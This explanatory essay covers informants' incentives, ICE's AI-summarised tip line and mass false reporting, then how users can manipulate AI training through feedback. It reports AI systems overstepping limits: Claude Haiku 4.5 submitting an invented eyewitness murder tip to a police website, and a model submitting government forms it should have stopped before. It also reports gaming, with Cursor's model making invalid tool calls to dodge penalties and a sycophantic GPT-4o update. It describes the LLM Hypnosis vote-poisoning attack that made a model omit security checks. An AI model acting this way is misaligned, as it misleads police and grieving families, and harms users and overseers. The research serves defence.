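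An overseer can learn from informants whose interests don't conflict if it questions them separately. Suppose an officer asks two villagers how many rebels came through last night, and will impose a long curfew if their answers differ. If both know the number and both think a curfew is the worst thing he might do, neither gains by lying when the other tells the truth. Wolitzky presents a general version of this scheme and admits that such a punishment may not exist. The scheme would also punish two honest villagers who had counted differently in the dark.

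The villagers can deceive the officer by agreeing on a false number beforehand. Opposed parties can also make deals. If the creditor would gain more from a mistaken judgment than the debtor would lose, he can pay the debtor to withhold a receipt. This is more likely when a third party would bear most of the loss from the mistake.

People who oppose each other on one matter may both want to hide another. Two rival smugglers who go to court over a debt will tell the judge a great deal about the debt, but neither will mention what they were trading. A judge who believes whatever they tell her will never learn of it, and a sceptical judge might, but only if she knows enough about the trade to notice what is missing.

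### Why pay people to take sides?

The informants discussed so far already had their information, but often someone has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans, each paid to support one side, can do this better than a neutral investigator.

Suppose a court must decide whether a field belongs to family A or family B. Each family may have an old deed. Searching for either deed costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one deed turns up, the family it favors gets the field. If both or neither turn up, the court splits the field. The court can't see how hard anyone has searched, so it can pay searchers based only on its final decision.

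A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever either family wins outright will stop after finding one deed, because finding the other would lead to a split. If he earns the bonus for a split, he can get it without searching at all. If he earns it only when family A wins, he will look only for A's deed. No bonus that depends on the decision gets him to complete both searches, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other.

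Now suppose the court hires an advocate for each family and pays a fee only to the winning family's advocate. If both search, each has a 24% chance of finding a deed while the other finds nothing (0.4 × 0.6). A fee of 42 is just enough to make searching worthwhile, since 24% of 42 is slightly more than the 10 that a search costs. On average the court pays about 20, the cost of the two searches. An advocate who finds the other family's deed will hide it, but this does little harm as long as the other advocate is looking for it too.

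The advantage depends on what the court can pay for. If it could pay an investigator for each deed he brought in, one investigator would be enough. In practice, many investigators gain mainly from outcomes, as a detective does when convictions earn him a promotion, and they have the same reason to stop early.

Advocates can also collude. If both search, each expects to gain almost nothing after costs. If B's advocate secretly doesn't search, A's advocate has a 40% chance of winning the fee. That chance is worth 16.8 on average and his search costs 10, so the two can share the difference of 6.8. The court will see one advocate with a deed and another who says he found nothing, just as it might after two honest searches. A second advocate also wouldn't help if both worked for people who wanted A to have the field.

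### What is missing when neighbours denounce each other

Most of the conditions these results depend on don't hold for wartime denunciation. For example, the army usually doesn't know what the informant wants. *Strategic Argumentation* considers a similar problem with financial advisers, who may be honest or may always recommend the fund that pays them a commission.

Hidden motives also make honest informants less credible. In the imaginary village with 20 rebel helpers, grudges cut the guilty share of the army's list from 23% to 13%. If the army could recognise the accusations made from grudges, it could discard them and bring the share back to 23%. Because it can't, it has to treat every accusation as 13% likely to be right, including those from villagers who have no quarrel with anyone.

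Assuming the worst about omissions works badly too. A denouncer wants an arrest, so a sceptical officer would assume that anything the denouncer leaves out would help the accused. If the denouncer says that his neighbour carries food into the hills at night but not who eats it, the officer would suppose that it goes to a shepherd. But an honest villager may not know who eats the food, or may know and be afraid to say. An officer who can't tell ignorance or fear from concealment will either dismiss many true reports or give up on scepticism. Informants can also fake evidence, like the leaflet in the Düsseldorf sofa.

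The accused would be the denouncer's natural opponent, because he has a strong interest in correcting a false story and often knows the facts best. But an armed group that acts on a secret report never hears from him. The Inquisition's *tacha* let the accused attack his accusers' motives, but he had to guess who they were. At Emol Central, the militia leader who chose the victims came from the rival hamlet, and nobody had the job of looking for evidence in the victims' favour.

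Many informants in a civil war have opposed interests, but they tend to report to different armies. When a man is killed because someone denounced him, and his family takes revenge by denouncing the informer to the other army, each army hears only one side of the quarrel.

Hearing from the accused would not help much if he could only deny the charge, because guilty people deny charges too. He needs something the overseer can check, like the cans of diesel Captain Prior opened at the petrol station in Baghdad.

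## What happens when AI systems process reports about other people?

Among today's reporting systems that use AI, the US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tip line is the closest parallel to wartime denunciation. Unlike most wartime armies, ICE can check part of what its informants tell it. When someone reports a neighbour for overstaying a visa, for example, analysts can look the neighbour up in government databases.

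### A summary and a category

DHS uses a language model to summarise and sort tips submitted to ICE online so that staff can find urgent ones faster. Palantir, a company that builds data systems for governments, supplies the tool, which runs on commercial language models with no extra training on the agency's data. If a tip is not in English, an analyst can click a button to translate the tipster's full description.

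The analysts work for Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that runs the tip line. According to ICE's *Supporting Statement A Suspicious/Criminal Activity Tip Reporting*, they search immigration and law enforcement databases, write a report and send it to the responsible field office, which may investigate. Tips about fraudulent applications for immigration benefits go to a different agency, US Citizenship and Immigration Services.

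DHS classifies the tip tool as "not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that federal rules define an AI use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement uses qualify by default, but officials can decide that a particular use does not. The classification exempts the tip tool from the minimum standards for high-impact tools, which include an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and a way for people to contest the outcome.

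The rating is reasonable if analysts read every tip in full and judge it for themselves. But the recommended category can affect which tips they open first, and so whom ICE investigates, even if it isn't the principal basis for any decision. The inventory also provides little information for assessing such ratings. Hendrix (2026) found in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields appeared to be empty.

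How carefully analysts read depends partly on how much time they have. ICE expects about 515,000 tips a year and allows 30 minutes of staff time for each. But Tompkins, a reporter in Vermont, found that in October 2025 ICE planned to hire 100 contract workers who would each process at least 80 web tips and 18 phone tips a shift. An eight-hour shift would leave them less than five minutes per tip.

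The plan was preliminary, and permanent staff may spend longer on the tips that contractors pass on. But HigherGov's contract forecast *HSI Tip Line Intake Support Services* (2025) describes the work as including searches of government systems for corroborating information. Someone with five minutes to read a tip, search several databases and pass on the result will probably rely heavily on the summary.

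### Terrorists and former partners

Officials present the tip line as a defence against serious crime. DHS announced more staff and money for it on June 2, 2025, the day after an attack on a pro-Israel demonstration in Boulder, Colorado. The suspect had allegedly overstayed a tourist visa. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department wanted tips about terrorism, gang crime and suspected sex trafficking.

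Officials have also invited people to report their former partners. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote online that his office had received a tip about someone's abusive ex, who had overstayed a visa and was now in line for deportation. He offered to help anyone whose ex was in the country illegally, whether or not the ex had abused them. According to Marcus, in *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*, DHS responded with a link to the ICE tip line and the slogan "From domestic abuser to deported loser".

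People were already reporting one another without encouragement. In 2017 ICE opened a separate hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants, which received 4,602 calls in its first five months. BuzzFeed News found from the agency's own report that more than one in five callers used it to report somebody. Hundreds of callers reported former spouses, neighbours and business rivals. Some acknowledged that the people they were reporting were in the country legally.

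VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reviewed descriptions of tips to the main ICE line in 2018. One woman had known about her husband's immigration status for years but reported him only after they had separated and were fighting over property. A restaurant worker reported his employer because he had to share some of his earnings with colleagues who he said were working illegally. Another caller said a gang member who had returned after deportation had threatened him. He had a personal stake too, but his tip was the kind officials say they want.

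Such callers resemble the volunteers in Bergemann's research, who come forward to denounce people they know, but they may not be typical. Reporters tend to choose memorable cases, and so did the comedian Ben Palmer, who set up a fake tip line and received hundreds of calls. *A comedian launched a fake DHS tip line to report undocumented immigrants* (Garsd, 2026) describes one man who wants a stranger deported for looking at his girlfriend in a Walmart. Palmer posts the calls for entertainment and cannot confirm who his callers are.

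Florida's state police opened a tip line for reporting agencies that did not comply with immigration law. Suncoast Searchlight obtained all 17 tips from the line's first months for *Florida residents use FDLE immigration tip line to report neighbors, acquaintances* (2026). Three seemed to concern people with whom the tipster had a personal quarrel, and two complained about loud parties. Seventeen tips are too few to estimate how common such complaints are, and the line had a different purpose from ICE's. But the tips show that people will use an official form for private complaints even when it asks about something else.

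No public figures show how many of ICE's tips are false. An ICE spokesman told VTDigger that even a breakdown of tips by type was "law enforcement sensitive", and the agency said in 2025 paperwork that it does not intend to publish statistics from the form. ICE may not have had good figures itself. Jody Fasenmyer, who runs the tip line, said in an interview from about 2021 that finding out what became of tips took a lot of time and manual work (GovernmentCIO Media & Research, *AI, Automation Improves ICE Call Center Efficiency*).

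### When a small grudge is enough

In Kalyvas's model, a villager denounces a neighbour when *x* > *qy*, where *x* is the gain from the neighbour's punishment, *q* is the risk of deadly retaliation and *y* is what the denouncer would then lose. On an anonymous web form, *q* is close to zero because the accused usually doesn't learn who sent the tip and has no rival army to turn to. If *y* is 100, as in Kalyvas's simulation, and *q* is one in a thousand, any gain above 0.1 is enough for a denunciation.

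With so little to fear, a tipster may care more about the time it takes to fill in the form, which ICE puts at 11 minutes. Kalyvas's model leaves out such costs. If *k* is the cost of reporting and *p* the chance that the authority acts, then with *q* near zero a person reports when

*px* > *k*.

Someone who thinks ICE has a 1% chance of acting will therefore send a tip if removing the other person is worth more than about 18 hours of his time. If he thinks the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to less than two hours. In the original model, this probability, *p*, did not affect whether someone would denounce, but here it does. When officials advertise successful deportations, they encourage people with weaker grudges to report, as well as people with information about serious crimes.

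ICE warns on the form that false information can lead to a fine or prison, and that it may record the sender's internet address. The warning gives people some reason not to lie, but it doesn't discourage malicious tips that are true.

Anonymity also protects some informants better than others, and the form may be safer for abusers than for the victims the DHS slogan addressed. A woman who reports a violent former partner may reveal her identity through details only she could know, and she has good reason to fear him, while a man who reports the partner he abused has less to fear from her.

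The US Congress has tried to keep abusers from using immigration officials in this way. Federal law bars officials from finding someone deportable using information that comes solely from a spouse who battered them. In a comment on the ICE form, the Tahirih Justice Center (2022), which represents survivors of gender-based violence, pointed out that officials cannot apply this rule to a tip if they don't know who sent it. It quoted a 2013 DHS instruction acknowledging that abusers often call their own marriages fraudulent for revenge or control. The centre wanted ICE to abolish the form or at least ask for the tipster's name and relationship to the accused. ICE added more than a dozen optional fields in December 2025, but none of them is for that relationship.

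One of the 17 Florida tips shows why the sender's relationship to the accused matters. The anonymous sender accused their wife of bigamy and of improperly seeking legal status under the Violence Against Women Act, which lets abused spouses apply without their abuser's help. The sender asked the state to consider deporting her. The sender could have been a deceived spouse or an abuser whose wife had asked for protection.

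### What a database can confirm

ICE's database searches protect against some false tips. If a man reports a rival for overstaying a visa and the rival is a citizen, an analyst can close the case quickly. But if the rival has overstayed, the search confirms the tip, and ICE may still be serving a private quarrel, as the soldiers did when they seized one family's illegal rifles and left the other family's alone.

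Databases are much less useful for checking whether somebody belongs to a gang or traffics women. A tipster who knows this can pair a minor claim that is easy to confirm with a serious one that is hard to check. Suppose a man correctly reports that his former wife's new boyfriend has overstayed his visa, and falsely adds that the boyfriend runs errands for a gang. ICE told VTDigger that it prioritises investigations by the seriousness of the allegation, so the gang claim may get the tip read sooner. If the analyst then confirms the overstay, ICE can arrest the boyfriend and try to deport him for that alone. Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens, but a tool that sorts tips by urgency gives anyone who wants a quick response more reason to make serious claims.

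### What a summary can leave out

Summaries can remove the clues that would make an analyst suspicious. Imagine that this tip reaches ICE:

> My ex is still here and his visa ran out in 2021. He is taking me to court over the car, which I paid for. My cousin heard he hangs around with gang people now. Somebody needs to do something about him.

A model might reduce the tip to "Subject overstayed visa in 2021 and has possible gang ties." The summary is accurate in a narrow sense, and an analyst with 80 tips to process would find it useful. But it omits the lawsuit and the fact that the writer is the man's former partner. The gang claim came from a cousin who had heard it from someone else, and the analyst can't infer that from "possible". The visa date, which the writer may know at first hand, now looks no better supported than the rumour.

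When an AI system summarizes a report, it may remove the angry tone. That may be an improvement, since tone is an unreliable guide to whether a report is true. The bigger loss is that tips from very different people start to look alike, because a careful witness's account and a bitter former partner's might each become one neat sentence in official language. That sentence may read more like a finding than an accusation.

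An analyst can still open the full tip, and a developer could tell a model to keep signs of a quarrel in its summaries. DHS's inventory entry doesn't include the model's instructions or any measure of how often it drops such details. Human staff also leave things out when they take notes. But staff who answer the phone can ask a caller how she knows, and ICE says they interview callers without a fixed script. They can't question the sender of a web tip unless the sender leaves contact details.

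Translation adds to the problem. An analyst who can't read a Portuguese tip sees an English summary first, and then perhaps a machine translation. Either one may omit phrases such as "people say" or "I think", which mark the limits of what the writer knows.

### Mass complaints on social media

Social media companies also depend on strangers' reports, and organised groups have learned to exploit this. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that was trying to get critics of the government thrown off its platform. Members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. Some also manufactured evidence by creating fake accounts in a target's name and then reporting the real account as the impostor.

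A thousand complaints from people acting together are no more informative than one, because they share a single source. Meta says it decides whether to remove content by judging it against its rules, not by the number of reports. It also treats organised false reporting as a violation in itself.

Ignoring the number of reports helps, but large groups can still get an innocent person banned. Suppose that a moderation system, human or automated, wrongly finds a violation in 2% of harmless posts. If one person reports one harmless post, its author has a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty. If a group reports 100 of the author's posts, and the system's errors on them are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful penalty is

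1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The group's reports led the system to make more decisions about the same person, each as accurate as before. If 100 people reported a single post, the model would probably give the same answer every time and the extra reports would achieve little, so a well-organised group would spread its reports over many posts.

Members of such a group risk little. The target usually can't see who complained, and each report takes a few seconds. A platform can penalise accounts that repeatedly file false reports, but the Vietnamese network used duplicate accounts, so losing one would not have mattered much.

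### Complaints that bring a refund

Customers of ride-hailing and delivery apps may get a refund if they report that a meal never arrived or that a driver was rude or dangerous, and the company may suspend the worker. The refund gives customers a reason to complain even if they don't dislike the driver, just as bounties in Afghanistan gave people a reason to hand over men they didn't dislike.

Uber has acknowledged the problem, and said in 2023 that it would identify riders who repeatedly got refunds through low ratings or complaints, and stop counting their ratings and allegations against drivers. Uber can do this because it knows which account each complaint came from, whereas ICE doesn't know who sent an anonymous tip. But the safeguard can't identify a rider who lies for the first time, and may never catch one who only occasionally invents a complaint.

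Rare lies can still end the job of someone who serves many customers. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 makes a false complaint, and that a company suspends any driver who receives three complaints in a year. A driver who makes 3,000 trips a year will receive three false complaints on average, and has about a 58% chance of reaching the limit without doing anything wrong. For a driver who makes 300 trips, the chance is about 0.4%. A company that counted complaints per trip would treat the two drivers more evenly, but it still couldn't tell which complaints were true.

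Companies have good reason to act quickly on some complaints. If a passenger says that a driver assaulted her, letting him keep driving while staff investigate could endanger others. A suspension also costs the company little if plenty of other drivers are available, while the driver loses his income from the first day. Like the army that would rather kill innocent villagers than miss a rebel, the company does not bear most of the harm from a false accusation.

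Uber says that people review its decisions to remove drivers. How much this protects drivers depends on what the reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber removed several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had made the decisions. The case concerned Uber's own fraud detection, not customers' complaints, but a reviewer who just approves what software recommends would not catch a false complaint either.

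### A false witness with no motive

On July 18, 2026, an AI system sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website where people can submit information about unsolved cases. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about one of the killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described the submission as an invented eyewitness account.

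Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page that asks for information about a murder. Anthropic disclosed this case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with others in which its models took unintended actions on real websites. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

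The model had no grudge against anyone in Philadelphia and nothing to gain from an arrest, so Kalyvas's condition does not explain why it sent the tip. Most of the historical safeguards would not have helped either. The Inquisition's lists of enemies and the Gestapo's questions about divorce were meant to uncover a motive, but there was none behind this tip, and the threat of prison on a form like ICE's is meant to deter people.

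Detectives had little reason to act on this tip, because the site had marked it as spam. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

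Accidental tips like this one raise the number of false reports without any increase in malice. A person needs time to write each false statement and may hesitate before sending it to the police, but an automated process can repeat the same mistake on thousands of pages. ICE's form includes a test meant to keep out automated spam, but even a perfect test would show only that a human sent the tip, which a language model may have written at that person's request.

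## Can users steer a model for everyone through their feedback?

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up clicks, users can try to influence what everyone is told, though a click may only mean "thanks". A supplement seller would like the model to praise supplements, and someone who finds safety warnings tiresome would like fewer of them in everyone's answers. Both are interested informants because the developer pools their ratings with everyone else's. If the developer used each person's ratings only to adjust that person's own answers, a dishonest rater would just get answers he didn't want.

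### Why a mean invites exaggeration

Suppose five people tell a developer how detailed a model's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their own number. If the developer uses the mean, the setting is 4.8. The person who prefers 7 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. The median, or middle rating, is 5 whether he reports 7 or 10. He can move it only by reporting less than 5, which would take it further from 7.

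| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, and four extra accounts at 10 | 7.1 | 7 |

If the developer uses the mean, the other users also have a reason to exaggerate. If all five exaggerate as much as it helps them, the ratings become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The exaggerations happen to cancel out, leaving a mean of 5, but the developer can no longer tell that most people wanted something near the middle.

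The median is strategyproof here, meaning nobody gains by misreporting. But it ignores how much people care, so three people with a mild preference outvote two with a strong one. It also relies on each person rating only once. In the bottom row of the table, the person at 7 opens four more accounts and gets exactly the setting he wanted.

### How raters can gain by lying

A model's answers vary in many ways, and raters usually pick between two answers instead of naming a number. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out when raters can still gain by lying under these conditions, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

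They suppose that *k* raters each compare *n* pairs of answers, which the raters don't choose. Every answer has *d* known features, such as its amount of detail or warnings, and every rater attaches a weight to each feature. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which they are more likely to pick the answer they value more. A dishonest rater chooses as if he had different weights. The developer estimates everyone's weights from their choices and looks for the model behaviour with the highest average value.

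A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the other raters do,

the rater's expected value from choosing honestly ≥ the rater's expected value from choosing as if with any other weights.

If lying could gain a rater at most a small amount *ε*, the method is *ε*-strategyproof.

Raters never state how strong their preferences are, but they can exaggerate them by choosing too consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who slightly prefers one answer will still pick the other fairly often. If they always pick the one they prefer, the developer will infer a much stronger preference than they have.

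Raters can also invent preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a developer must choose between two answers, and one of the two raters cares only about detail while the other cares only about warnings.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Amount of warnings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
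| Total if the first pretends to dislike warnings | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses answer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warnings as much as he likes detail, the developer concludes that A is worthless to him and switches to B, which the rater actually prefers. This trick defeats a published method that maximises the raters' total value. A similar trick works against another method, which is meant to help whichever rater is worst off.

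In the worst case, one rater who lies can make a model almost useless to everyone. Suppose one answer gives all the other raters what they want, while a second gives the liar a tiny benefit and contains a lot of something nobody cares about, such as rhyme. The liar pretends to love rhyme as strongly as the method allows, and the developer picks the second answer. This works only because the other raters' real preferences are so weak that, added together, they are no stronger than the liar's invented one.

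### What it costs to make lying pointless

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average value. With ten raters that is 10%, and collecting more ratings does not help.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. If an election has at least three possible winners and the voting rule involves no randomness, the rule can be strategyproof only if one voter always decides the result. A training method that chooses between several answers is in effect a voting rule, so the theorem applies to it.

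Letting one rater decide can be very wasteful. Suppose his favourite answer is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the other nine raters, while another answer is worth 1 to each of them and 0.99 to him. He gets his favourite, with a total value of about 1, although the other answer would have produced 9.99. Adding chance doesn't remove the problem, because a strategyproof method must then be a lottery between rules where one rater decides and rules that can only choose between two fixed answers.

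The theorem covers raters who might rank the options in any order. It doesn't apply to the median of the five ratings, because those settings lay on a line and everyone preferred the ones nearer to their own number. The theorem also shows only that every strategyproof method has bad cases, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

### A separate median for each feature

To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a developer can adjust each feature of a model's behaviour separately, like a row of dials. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

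1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's choices. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain the choices.)
2. Work out a range of other weights that would also fit the choices reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

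If the features can be adjusted independently, the best behaviour has each feature at its maximum when its median weight is positive and at its minimum when that weight is negative. Someone who wants more detail therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how much he wants it, and could change the result only by pretending to want less detail.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, an error might tip a median from positive to negative, and that leaves raters a small opening. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the guarantee is that with high probability

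gain from lying ≤ constant × *κ* × √(*d*/*n*).

The number *κ* is small if the rater's comparisons cover all the ways the model might behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit on what a liar can gain.

The model also falls short of the best possible average value by at most roughly √(*d*/*k*) plus a multiple of *k*√(*d*/*n*). The second term grows with the number of raters unless each makes many more comparisons. With 1,000 raters, each would need to make well over a million comparisons for that term to be small, ignoring constants. The method may do better than its guarantee, but few chatbot users will rate even a thousand answers.

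The first part shrinks with more raters only if the median weight is close to the mean, and it isn't when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike warnings, with a weight of −1, and 40% badly want them, with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so adding warnings would increase the average value. But the median is −1, so the method would remove them however many raters took part. The dials are also an idealisation, because a model can't add warnings to an answer without making it longer.

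### Votes that can't be exaggerated

Standard training may already be harder to exploit than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a case where raters always choose the answer they prefer but can't show how strongly they prefer it. The developer in this case pools the votes without tracking who cast them, and trains on the same mix of questions the model will later face. The trained model then affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer that rater prefers.

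A rater gains nothing by lying to such a system. In the example with two answers, the first rater votes for B and the second for A, so the model gives each answer about half the time. If the first rater pretends to dislike warnings, he still votes for B, so the model's answers don't change.

The disadvantage is again that a majority with mild preferences can override a minority with a lot at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in the worst case. But the strategyproof version lost only a limited share of the best possible value in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

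This protection applies to lies about a given set of questions, but chatbot users choose what to ask and how often to vote. Someone who votes a hundred times on one question has a hundred times as much influence on it as someone who votes once.

### What one user's votes changed

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage one such user could do. The attacker could write prompts and vote on answers, but could not edit the answers or the training data. The attacker's prompts sometimes got the model to produce false or harmful content, and the attacker voted for that content when it appeared.

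The researchers built a training set of 2,000 examples to imitate a service's records, rather than attacking a live service. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on this set and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B.

Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the model chose the falsehood about as often as chance after the weaker version and more often than chance after the stronger one. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the change.

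Real users seldom give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the financial news, the model returned to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of which came from the attacker. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, his content appeared in 16% of answers.

Computer code was much easier to corrupt. With only 200 examples from the attacker, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it deny a fact it has learned. Insecure code is the most worrying of their results, because it is easy to induce and the programmer who asks for help may not notice the missing check.

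Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. In the tests with financial news, 100 examples from the attacker among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to give the false answer to 73% of two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share of the total. For direct preference optimisation, a second common training method, they report figures of only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones, though they describe the results as comparable.

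### How close this comes to a real service

Hillel and colleagues contacted major AI companies about the problem but could not test the safeguards in commercial systems. They also got GPT-5 to produce the attacker's content, the first step of the attack, but could not retrain it on the votes. Both of their training methods also omit the reward model that many developers use.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that uses a reward model, trained on a million answers from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which ones would receive a heart emoji. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data, which made each heart count for far more than it would in a random sample. Even so, if one person's 200 hearts all went into the data, they would make up 0.2% of the positive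 examples, a smaller share than Hillel and colleagues tested in their attack.

Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial, but they did no major filtering. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, and an attempt to filter out such data had helped only slightly. They instead balanced the reward model for hearts with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and too much emphasis on hearts led the model to end answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

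A reward model for safety should penalise dangerous answers, but it probably wouldn't notice a believable falsehood about a company's shares.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on what users do as well as what they tell it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updating the model as often as every five hours, using signals such as whether users keep the code it writes. In one test, this increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%. Faking approval by keeping bad code takes more effort than clicking a button, but an attacker could keep the code in a project he never uses.

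Cursor's experience also shows that filtering can backfire. The company used to discard examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. The model then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Cursor now counts those requests as failures. It also tests each version before release, but tests of general ability could miss a narrow change like the one in Hillel's experiments.

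Testing a model on users doesn't provide independent evidence of its quality if the developer also trained it on user ratings, because a taste for agreeable answers could raise its scores in both training and testing. Before releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

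### Is user feedback worth having?

A developer could avoid these risks by ignoring user feedback, but it would also miss complaints about real mistakes. Researchers disagree about how useful those complaints are for training.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people typed after receiving an answer, such as a request to label the axis of a chart. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and then trained two small models on the rewrites. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered scores in all four.

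Learning from praise was also risky. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that people sometimes praised a model for doing something harmful that it should have refused to do.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen (who also worked on *LLM Hypnosis*) and Abend (2026) argue that the problem is how researchers measure improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors when they asked it to improve the answers, and 96% when they also gave it a simulated user's comment.

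With 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for one model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. These figures are less certain because human annotators often disagreed with the AI judge that decided whether each fix had worked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, shown both versions of Gemini's answers to real complaints, chose the corrected one only 34% of the time. AI judges often reward better style and miss the correction. Liu and colleagues also used AI systems to score answers, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers without retraining them, so they haven't shown that training on feedback works.

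Even honest feedback can be wrong for other people. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a good reason to complain, but the next person may want cheese. In the real conversations, an AI model judged that 47.9% of the complaints should affect the answer for everyone who asked the same question. A person who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

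A written comment is also more useful than a click. In the tests with planted errors, telling Gemini only that something was wrong, which is about all a thumbs-down conveys, raised its success rate by 3 percentage points, while explaining how to fix the error raised it by 9. The developer can also check what a comment claims. If a user writes that a command will delete every account, the developer can run the command on a test database.

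### Limiting each person's influence

A developer can keep using feedback from users but limit how much any one person's ratings count. Some of the most detailed work on this concerns Community Notes, a system on the social network X where users write and rate corrections to posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates that attacking it with ten accounts would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for the accounts. Attackers need to rate particular notes, so X now also recalculates scores using only ratings it asked contributors to give. A chatbot company could similarly ask randomly chosen users to rate answers, so that someone with a cause to promote could rate only when asked.

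Another option is to give more weight to people with a good record, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes. But an attacker could rate honestly for months to build a reputation, then use it on a few notes that matter to him. A large enough group could also shift the consensus that determines whose record looks good.

Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by people's votes on pairs of answers, have the same weakness, and companies have an interest in how their own models rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. This is unlikely to catch people who mix dishonest votes with honest ones or spread their votes across many accounts.

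People can make a favourite model look better than it is by asking only the questions it answers best, even if every vote they cast is honest and accurate. One remedy is to group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that many votes on one subject have less effect.

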